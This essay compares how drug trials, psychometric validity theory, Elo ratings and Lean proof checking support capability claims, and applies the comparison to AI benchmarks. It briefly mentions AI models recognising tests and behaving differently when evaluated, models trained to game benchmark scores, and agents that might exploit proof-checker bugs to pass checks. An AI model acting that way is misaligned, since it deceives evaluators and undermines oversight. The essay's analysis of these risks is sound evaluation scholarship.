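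The AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho thinks drug researchers should rely less on explanations of mechanism. *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era* compares drug research with early machine translation, when programmers tried to write down the rules by which people understand and produce language. Their systems worked only in narrow areas. Translation improved greatly when researchers let computers learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, without waiting for linguists to explain language. Cho admits that such systems can pick up misleading correlations and may fail when conditions change.

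Researchers have to test a drug on people no matter how they found it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, so a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a drug will work.

### What US law requires

Under a 1938 law, the FDA could judge a new drug only on its safety. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) describes how the FDA told the manufacturer of a drug called Lutrexin that the company's studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but allowed the drug onto the market anyway. After Congress added an effectiveness requirement in 1962, the company resubmitted its evidence, and a panel of experts found it inadequate.

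The law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. It doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism. Capability claims about AI systems are similar in that they also concern what a system will reliably do under stated conditions.

For decades the FDA generally expected two such trials. In June 2026 it issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how a company can rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that this route used to be the exception.

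Knowing a drug's mechanism can help a company that has only one trial. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA will interpret that trial's result in light of early trials that support the drug's mechanism and dose. But a company can also use other kinds of supporting evidence.

### What a trial rules out

Most people with a cold recover within about a week whatever they take. A company that gave a useless pill to a hundred of them could report nearly a hundred recoveries. A control group, which doesn't get the drug, lets researchers see how many people would have recovered anyway. If the control group takes a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient, neither the patients nor their doctors need to know who is taking the drug. Their hopes for it then affect both groups equally.

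A control group is misleading if its members differ from the treated patients in ways other than the treatment. In 1987 researchers compared 2,656 women who had taken oestrogen with 3,437 who hadn't, and found a lower death rate among those who had. But *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) points out that researchers also noticed that women who didn't take the hormone were more likely to be victims of homicide. Oestrogen can't prevent homicide, so the groups must have differed in some other way.

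Randomisation deals with this problem by assigning treatment by chance. If the groups are large, they will probably be similar even in ways that nobody has thought of, so researchers don't need a complete theory of what affects the disease. When researchers randomly assigned women to hormone treatment or a placebo, the treatment appeared to increase the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. Some doctors think the result doesn't apply to women in their fifties, because many of the women in the trial were older.

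Researchers also need to decide in advance which outcome will count. Suppose they measure 20 independent outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so if they can choose the outcome afterwards, they will probably be able to report an effect that the drug doesn't have.

Designing a trial still takes a lot of background knowledge. Researchers have to choose a sensible dose, suitable patients, an outcome that matters and a long enough follow-up period, since a one-month trial can't detect harm that takes a year to appear. They also usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's health, which is false for many vaccines because they can also protect unvaccinated people.

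### A drug that improved the measurement and killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is probably medicine's best-known warning about surrogate measures. After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent these deaths.

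The trial tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. It began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with sudden cardiac death as the main outcome and total deaths as the second, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs to see whether any suppressed their extra beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that this worked for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 went on to the random comparison with a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded for everyone in the comparison, as judged by the surrogate measure of suppressing extra beats.

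In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many people were dying. The table shows the deaths at that point and in the final analysis.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths in the 1991 analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| – from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
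| – from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| – from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The final totals, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) also gives, amount to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, over an average of ten months. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference. The trial of the third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when the organisers stopped it, also because of excess deaths.

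Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the extra deaths among patients taking encainide and flecainide especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat. Without a comparable placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed such deaths on the disease they were treating. The researchers established the harm, but *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) still lists its mechanism as unknown.

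A surrogate can fail when it merely shares a cause with the outcome. If a damaged heart produces both extra beats and sudden deaths, suppressing the beats won't prevent the deaths. That would explain an unchanged death rate, but the rate more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done some harm that doctors couldn't detect by counting extra beats.

AI test scores can mislead in both ways. Among models that nobody has trained for a particular chemistry exam, those with high scores may well be more useful to chemists. If a developer trains a model on very similar questions, its score may rise without the model becoming more useful. The training could even make the model less useful in a laboratory. For example, if the exam gives no credit for "I don't know", the model may learn to guess confidently.

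So testers need evidence that raising the score in this particular way also makes the model more useful, because a past correlation between scores and usefulness isn't enough to show that. They can get this evidence from workplace trials of AI.

The FDA accepts some surrogates. Lower blood pressure is one, because many trials have linked it to fewer strokes. The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run further trials to check whether the drug provides that benefit. AI developers could treat a new benchmark as provisional in the same way.

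### Does proof of a cause require a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that showing a treatment causes an effect normally takes evidence both that the treatment makes a difference and that some mechanism links it to the effect, so a controlled comparison is not enough. They pointed out that doctors didn't fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer, or that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, until someone had found a mechanism.

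Howick thinks these cases support the opposite conclusion, because waiting for a mechanism led to deaths. He adds that doctors accepted aspirin and anaesthetics without a known mechanism. Doctors thought they knew the mechanism for drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, and relying on it led them to harm their patients.

He gives two general reasons for caution. The body is so complicated that researchers rarely know every process a drug affects. Even a process they know about may respond unexpectedly, and he cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

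Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, replies that critics have misread the thesis. Researchers need to establish that some mechanism exists, but they don't need to know its details. Large, careful trials can be enough to establish this, because if they rule out chance, bias and other explanations, there must be some mechanism behind the result. He adds that trials are rarely good enough to do this on their own.

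This makes the thesis much easier to accept, but it also removes most of the disagreement about drugs like aspirin. Howick answers that showing that a drug makes a difference already shows that it is a cause. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, also finds the thesis ambiguous, and defends two weaker versions of it but not the stronger ones.

A deliberately absurd trial from 2001 shows the remaining disagreement most clearly. The researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been hospitalized with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, then had someone say a prayer for one group in 2000. The people in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer, and the differences were statistically significant.

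Williamson says we should reject this result because nothing in current science would allow a prayer to change the past. Howick says we can reject it by looking at the trial itself. The differences were tiny, death rates were similar in both groups, and it isn't clear that the researcher chose the outcomes in advance. These are good criticisms, but most people would reject the result even if the trial had been perfect. They would be relying on general knowledge about causes, which is much less detailed than an account of a mechanism.

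Both philosophers accept that a known mechanism can sometimes make a trial unnecessary. Williamson's example is a machine that adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. Early studies suggested it raised survival in babies with a severe lung condition from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood exactly how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five more randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died.

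Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps doctors judge whether a trial result applies to patients unlike those in the trial. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010) reports that many supporters of evidence-based medicine accept this use of mechanisms, though they generally rank trials above other evidence.

Williamson's version of the thesis is easy to satisfy for AI. When one model reliably beats another on new questions, the models must differ internally, even if testers can't identify the difference.

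### Should doctors trust AI that nobody can explain?

Medical ethicists have used the history of drugs to argue about diagnostic AI. Such a system might learn from millions of eye scans to recognise a disease, but even its developers can't say how it reaches a particular diagnosis. Some critics think doctors shouldn't rely on a system that can't justify its conclusions.

Those who disagree reply that doctors already use treatments nobody can explain, and often can't fully explain their own judgements. They add that doctors have done great harm by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory wrong. On this argument, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk for no good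 reason.

The argument has strict conditions. Hospitals should use a system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with ordinary care using outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

A common objection concerns a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate for the hospitals that supplied the data, because they usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

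Defenders of opaque AI rightly answer that the network predicted deaths correctly under existing care, and that nobody had tested it as a way of choosing who gets care. But they underestimate how easily people start using a model that predicts deaths to make that choice. Seeing how a model uses a fact such as asthma helps people notice the problem before anyone is hurt.

Other critics argue that a less accurate system could be better for patients if doctors understood it well enough to use it properly. This is an objection to judging systems by accuracy alone, since accuracy is a surrogate for patients' health, but not to controlled comparison. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to use one system or the other and see whose patients do better.

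### How testing AI differs from testing a drug

A drug stays the same after its trial. US rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the test drug to have a standard identity, strength and purity, so the results apply to the pills that people later buy. The arrhythmia trial ran for nearly two years before its organisers stopped the first two drugs. In that time, an AI developer might release several new models and change the tools or safeguards around a model without renaming it. Few people may still be using the tested system by the time a long trial ends.

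AI testers also have an advantage over drug researchers, because they can give two models the same questions. Suppose an old model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and a new one gets 640. If each had answered a different random set of questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4.3 percentage points, so the 4-point gain might be due to chance.

If two models answered the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them got right help show which is better. Suppose there are 120 of these, and the new model got 80 right and the old one 40. If the models were equally good, each should get about 60 right, give or take 11, so chance is a poor explanation for the new model's 80. A tester can run this comparison in hours and repeat it whenever the model changes.

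Hiding the test from the model is harder. Patients in a drug trial don't have to know whether they are taking the drug, and the drug can't react to being in a trial. Some AI models show signs of recognising tests, for instance by writing in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. They may behave differently as a result.

A model that recognises it is being tested might fail or behave well in the test and do something else in ordinary use. This is a problem when testers want to show that a model can't or won't do something dangerous. It matters much less for a high score on difficult problems, since recognising a test doesn't supply the answers.

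The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions of use, whereas people use general-purpose AI models for almost anything. Testers can check only a small share of those uses, and some are too dangerous to try. The FDA faces a similar problem with treatments for nerve gas, because it would be unethical to poison volunteers. It therefore proposed to accept animal studies in such cases, but only if scientists understand reasonably well how the poison causes harm and how the treatment prevents it. Testers can't fully test whether an AI model could design a dangerous virus either, and they usually know much less about how the model works than pharmacologists know about nerve gas.

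## Intelligence tests: naming what a score measures

Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is, and nobody can count it the way researchers in a drug trial count deaths and recoveries. But psychologists have argued at length about when a tester may claim that a test measures intelligence, memory or reasoning, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their arguments.

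### Binet's scale for Paris schools

In the early 1900s the French psychologist Alfred Binet joined a committee that needed a way to identify Paris pupils for special classes. Doctors already had words for different degrees of mental disability, but two doctors could use the same word for quite different children. In 1905 Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale of 30 tasks in order of difficulty. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and one of the hardest was to explain the difference between two abstract words.

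Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, calls Binet and Simon's work atheoretical. They said intelligence was the faculty of judgment but had no theory of how judgment works, and they deliberately left open whether a child's difficulties were inborn. They took the child's age into account and wanted the scores to agree with an outside standard, such as teachers' opinions.

That was enough for the purpose. A school can check whether the test picks the right pupils by seeing how they do in class. It doesn't need a theory of intelligence for this, just as a mine owner didn't need a theory of heat.

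Binet's American followers treated the score as a measure of inborn intelligence, and campaigners used test results to support the immigration limits of 1924 and laws that allowed forced sterilisation. Binet's results couldn't justify this, because he had never tried to find out why a child scored badly.

### What a general factor summarises

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who were good at judging the pitch of a note also tended to be good at judging brightness and weight. He concluded that these judgments all drew on one general ability, which he later called *g*. To find it, he developed factor analysis, a method that tries to explain many correlations between tests with a few unobserved quantities.

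Suppose a large group of children takes four tests. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they don't rise or fall together.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory for digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

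These invented correlations fit a simple pattern more neatly than real results ever do. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the general factor: 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Four loadings can therefore replace six correlations, and with 20 tests, 20 loadings would replace 190 correlations.

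It is tempting to conclude that a single ability causes all the scores. But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern can appear without one. Imagine 100 small, unrelated skills. The vocabulary test uses 81 of them, picked at random, arithmetic uses 64, the puzzles 49 and the memory test 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 52 skills, which is 81% of 64. If every skill counts equally, the correlation between two tests is

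number of shared skills ÷ √(skills in one test × skills in the other)

For vocabulary and arithmetic, the correlation is 51.84 ÷ √(81 × 64) = 0.72. On average, the other five correlations also match the table, although no single ability produces them.

The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it records only which scores go together. It also leaves out anything that all the children can do equally well, which an AI model may be unable to do. If every child could remember yesterday's lesson, for example, that ability would have no effect on the correlations, so factor analysis would not reveal it.

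The American psychologist Edwin Boring tried to avoid the problem in 1923 by proposing that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this definition as a starting point, to be used until psychologists knew more. It has the same drawbacks as Bridgman's later view of temperature.

Akbay argues that intelligence research never got far past this stage. Thermometers and the understanding of heat improved together, but intelligence testers relied too much on correlations between tests. They made their tests fairer and more consistent without explaining much about intelligence, a pattern Akbay calls "degenerate bootstrapping".

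This seems right about the lack of explanation but a little harsh on the tests, since the scores do help predict how people will do at work. Still, AI developers run the same risk if they check each new benchmark only against older ones.

### Three ways to justify the name

The question of whether a test measures what its name claims is one of construct validity, and psychologists have given three main answers.

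Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct, such as reasoning ability, gets its meaning from a web of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. Reasoning ability helps people with logic problems and number series. It goes along with good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, and has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show these relations.

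In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that testers should justify both what they conclude from a score and how they use it, and Michael Kane later took the same view. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard illustrated why use matters with the entrance exam for US medical schools. If applicants drop humanities courses to prepare for the science questions, the exam may become worse at identifying students who will succeed, even though its questions haven't changed. On Messick and Kane's view, the schools would then have to justify their use of the exam again.

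Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a much stricter condition in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury rise. In the example with 100 skills, a test of general intelligence would not meet it, however well the test predicted school marks, because no general ability would exist to cause the scores.

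Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should follow Cronbach and Meehl. Borsboom's condition requires more than anyone can now show about a language model. Researchers who study the insides of models have found parts that correspond to narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but have not yet convincingly found any for something as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that testers should stop claiming to measure reasoning in machines, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

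Messick and Kane's approach is easier to satisfy, but it does little to help testers define reasoning. Kane accepted that abstract constructs usually need a supporting network, so testers can use a network to define reasoning and then ask Messick and Kane's questions about how people use the score.

Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms, if any, have a network precise enough to single them out. Freiesleben replies that psychologists find it hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas testers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same AI models. This is a real advantage, but it is smaller than it looks because many models are closely related, and correlations across closely related models are much weaker evidence than correlations across the same number of unrelated ones. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*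 (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which developers had built from a very small number of others.

### Building a reasoning benchmark in four steps

Freiesleben's procedure begins before anyone writes a question.

1. The tester draws up the network. It lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences, judging logical arguments and planning, and gives each a weight. It also states how reasoning should relate to other abilities, for example positively to working memory and not at all to emotional intelligence.
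2. The tester builds a benchmark for each task. A question about sequences might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The questions should represent the task fairly, and the models shouldn't have seen them in training. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. If a company will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, they should also predict how well models fill in tax forms.
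3. The tester combines the results into one reasoning score per model and checks, across many models, whether these scores have the expected correlations. If they rise with emotional intelligence, the benchmark may be testing something extra, perhaps because its puzzles are stories about people's feelings.
4. If the results don't match the network, the tester changes the benchmarks or the network and tries again.

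The last step is the hardest. If scores for reasoning and working memory turn out to be unrelated, one of the benchmarks may be poor, or the two abilities may be separate in AI models even though they are correlated in people. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a theory and its instruments together, so either could be responsible for a failure.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to check them carefully. A tester could also write a second working-memory benchmark in a different format. If scores on the two benchmarks correlated with each other but not with reasoning scores, the network would start to look wrong.

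A tester free to change both sides can nearly always make them agree. Changing the network also changes what "reasoning" means, so two teams could measure different things under the same name. Sühr and colleagues borrow a safeguard from Meehl, who wanted researchers to make predictions that would very probably fail if their theory were wrong. For a revised network, that means predicting the correlations for a new set of models before testing them.

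The procedure requires a lot of theory about reasoning, but none about what a mind is or what happens inside a model. Binet needed less theory because teachers could tell him whether his scale had picked the right children. His American followers needed much more because they claimed the scale measured inborn intelligence, which teachers couldn't confirm. So the view that measurement requires a theory of the construct seems right for a claim like "better at reasoning", but too strong for a test whose users can check its results directly.

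### A definition of general intelligence for machines

Freiesleben's example of a network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which many psychologists consider the best-supported account of human abilities. Its bottom level contains narrow skills such as continuing sequences, its middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning, and its top level is *g*. Psychologists built the theory over decades by applying factor analysis to many tests.

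*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers long debated "general intelligence" with little reference to this work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 of 100 points, and divided those points among narrower skills. For example, induction is worth four of the points for reasoning and deduction two. The definition is based on tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time.

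| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

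Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as a user's preferences from last week. Both models scored zero on this. They could work with a lot of text within one conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat that as compensating for the missing memory.

The labels in the table may not describe exactly what the scores measure. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, and the six points it lost were all on tasks that involved sound, images or a mixture. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports a similar pattern for reasoning, with the top models scoring 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as written descriptions. A low score for "reasoning" or "working memory" may therefore partly reflect poor vision, which is a fault in the test if it is meant to measure reasoning.

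Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists developed CHC independently of any verdict about AI, but argues that whoever adapts the tests to machines and sets the weights should disclose those decisions. The weights greatly affect the scores. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning were worth 20 points each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20, GPT-4 would score 39 and GPT-5 would score 79. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%.

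GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven abilities and equally well on the other three, so no set of weights could give it a lower total. Someone who accepts the individual scores but not CHC can still conclude that GPT-5 was more capable across this range of tasks. The claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general intelligence depends on CHC, the choice of tasks and the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, estimated in 2025 a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that newer models had strengthened this view.

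After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither specified a definition or a test, and adds that researchers have no generally accepted test.

### Do human tests work on machines?

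Sühr and colleagues compare giving AI models human psychological tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument rests on how psychologists make a test. They write questions, try them out on a sample of people and keep the ones that depend strongly on the trait they want to measure. A simple model of a person's score on one question is

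X = a + bT + e

where T is the person's level of the trait, b is how strongly the score depends on it, a is a constant for that question and e is everything else, including luck. Psychologists estimate a and b from people's answers. For an AI model, b could be close to zero, in which case the same answer is hardly any evidence of the trait.

A test compares two groups fairly only if members with the same level of the trait it measures tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it when they use a test in a new language or culture. Sühr and colleagues want AI researchers to check for it before they compare models with people.

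A personality questionnaire can make a model look like a fairly typical person when the model gives every question the same answer, as some models seem to do. The questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores some statements in reverse. A model that strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets 5 for the first and 1 for the second, an average of 3. The human averages for the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66.

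Intelligence tests are harder to pass by accident, since a model can't solve a puzzle by agreeing with everything. But models can get the right answers in a different way from people. To repeat a list of digits backwards, a person has to hold the digits in mind, whereas a language model still has the whole list in its input. A perfect score shows that the model can do this task, but it is poor evidence that the model has the kind of memory that helps people with many other tasks.

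Correlations between AI benchmarks don't solve the problem either, because they may mainly reflect how much computing power went into training. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way of ranking models but object to calling the scores measurements of intelligence. They want researchers to design new tests for AI or recalibrate human tests on AI models, though they admit that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote the AGI definition.

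Freiesleben agrees that CHC is a theory of human abilities and may not fit machines, and that testers can't simply give models an existing IQ test, partly because the models may have seen the questions in training. But when people hear that a model is good at something like "reasoning", they will expect it to have related abilities, as a person who reasons well usually does. If testers start from the human network, they have to check those expectations, and they can revise the network if the expectations are wrong.

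The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Sühr and colleagues also recommend nomological networks, and they say a claim about "machine intelligence" has to fit the network for human intelligence. They differ from Freiesleben mainly in wanting researchers to look for new constructs that describe how AI models differ from one another, some of which may have no human counterpart.

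The better approach probably depends on what the tester wants to call the result. A developer who advertises a gain in "reasoning" should show that the score correlates with the other things people associate with reasoning. A developer who reports higher accuracy on five-step logic puzzles doesn't have to show that, but gives customers less reason to expect improvement on anything else.

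## Chess and machine-checked proofs: success settled by a rule

Two people who disagree about what chess ability is will still agree about who won a game, because the rules define checkmate. Similarly, mathematicians can now settle whether many proofs are correct by having a computer check every step. This makes chess and mathematics the clearest cases of machine success, but it is often unclear what else follows from a win or a proof.

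### Elo ratings

Most chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If A's rating is Ra and B's is Rb, A's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose player A is rated 1,800 and player B is rated 1,600. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the maximum change is 20 points, A gains about 5 for beating B and loses about 15 for losing to B.

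This calculation does not refer to openings, tactics or memory. It works the same way for a grandmaster and for a program that searches millions of positions, so nobody needs a theory of chess skill to use it.

The formula assumes that strength is one-dimensional. A 200-point lead means odds of about 3.16 to 1. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A's odds against C should be 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 0.91 per game. Playing A against C would test this. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, A might score 76% against B, B 76% against C, and C 76% against A. All three would then have about the same rating, and the formula would wrongly predict 50% for every pairing. Some opponents' styles do trouble chess players, but ratings still predict results fairly well.

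Players' ratings are also comparable only if the players belong to a connected pool. Predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a club changes no prediction within it. If no chain of games connects two clubs, a rating of 2,000 may indicate quite different playing strength in each.

Ratings can hide progress for the same reason. If everyone in a pool improves equally, nobody's rating goes up. Programmers can easily avoid this by keeping last year's chess program and playing the new one against it.

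Similar ratings exist for programming contests. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 had a rating of 2,727 on the contest site Codeforces, which put it among the best 200 human competitors, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future*. OpenAI's own chief scientist had 2,665. By the chess formula, a lead of 62 points gives an expected score of about 0.59, so o3 was only a little stronger. (Some statistical models infer ability from test answers with much the same formula, treating each question as an opponent.)

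A chess rating doesn't measure ability at tasks outside the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it couldn't play draughts.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. AI models now write most of the Lean code that mathematicians once had to write by hand.

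The proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Searle could accept a machine's proof without conceding that the machine understood it.

A result from December 2026 shows how little the author's reputation matters. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which send each vector in a space to a vector in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. If an operator turns ordinary space around a vertical axis, vectors on the axis stay on it and vectors in the horizontal plane stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces. The problem was whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, has such a subspace on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a kind of space with lengths and angles. The subspace had to be closed, meaning it contains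 its limit points, and it couldn't be just zero or the whole space.

Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by building an operator without one. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. Claude joined larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, using operators that eventually send every vector to zero. It then made small adjustments that let it pass to a single operator on an infinite-dimensional space.

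In 2023 two mathematicians, including Per Enflo, who had solved a related problem in the 1980s, posted papers arguing for the opposite answer. Claude's theorem has passed the checker, and *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) points out that the theorem and those papers can't both be right.

### What people still have to check

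Lean checks the proof against the statement in the file, which may differ from the one its author intended. If the Lean file had omitted "infinite-dimensional", the invariant subspace problem would have become trivial, because a line has no subspaces except zero and itself, so any operator on a line would have been a counterexample. Lean would have correctly accepted the proof, but the real problem would still have been open.

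Go Check Yourself guarded against this by expanding the definitions in Anthropic's statement until only terms from Lean's standard mathematical library remained. It confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. A proof about Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, would only have repeated results from the 1980s.

It also deleted the condition that the subspace must be closed. That makes the theorem false, because anyone can build an invariant subspace by starting with one vector, applying the operator repeatedly, and taking all finite combinations of the results. Lean rejected the altered file. Three separately written checkers accepted the original.

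A reader of Computational Complexity asked people familiar with Lean and reported that errors are more likely to come from a badly coded statement than from a bug in Lean. Another reader suspected that a swarm of AI agents might find a bug and exploit it. That worry is reasonable for agents whose goal is to pass the check, and it is a good reason to use several checkers, since the same trick would have to fool all of them.

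Checking the statement is easiest when mathematicians have already agreed on a formal version. In August 2026 Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that Claude's statement of the theorem matched the one in the standard library.

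It is harder with a new and technical result. Anthropic has also published a Lean proof by Claude of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how many steps it takes to calculate certain algebraic formulas. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Anthropic adds that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper.

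Readers can check some counterexamples without Lean. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how, in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test on its derivatives, it can be reversed. To check a counterexample, a reader only has to run the test and find two inputs that give the same output.

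### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each met when at least one of its three options holds. The solver must determine whether any assignment of yes and no satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

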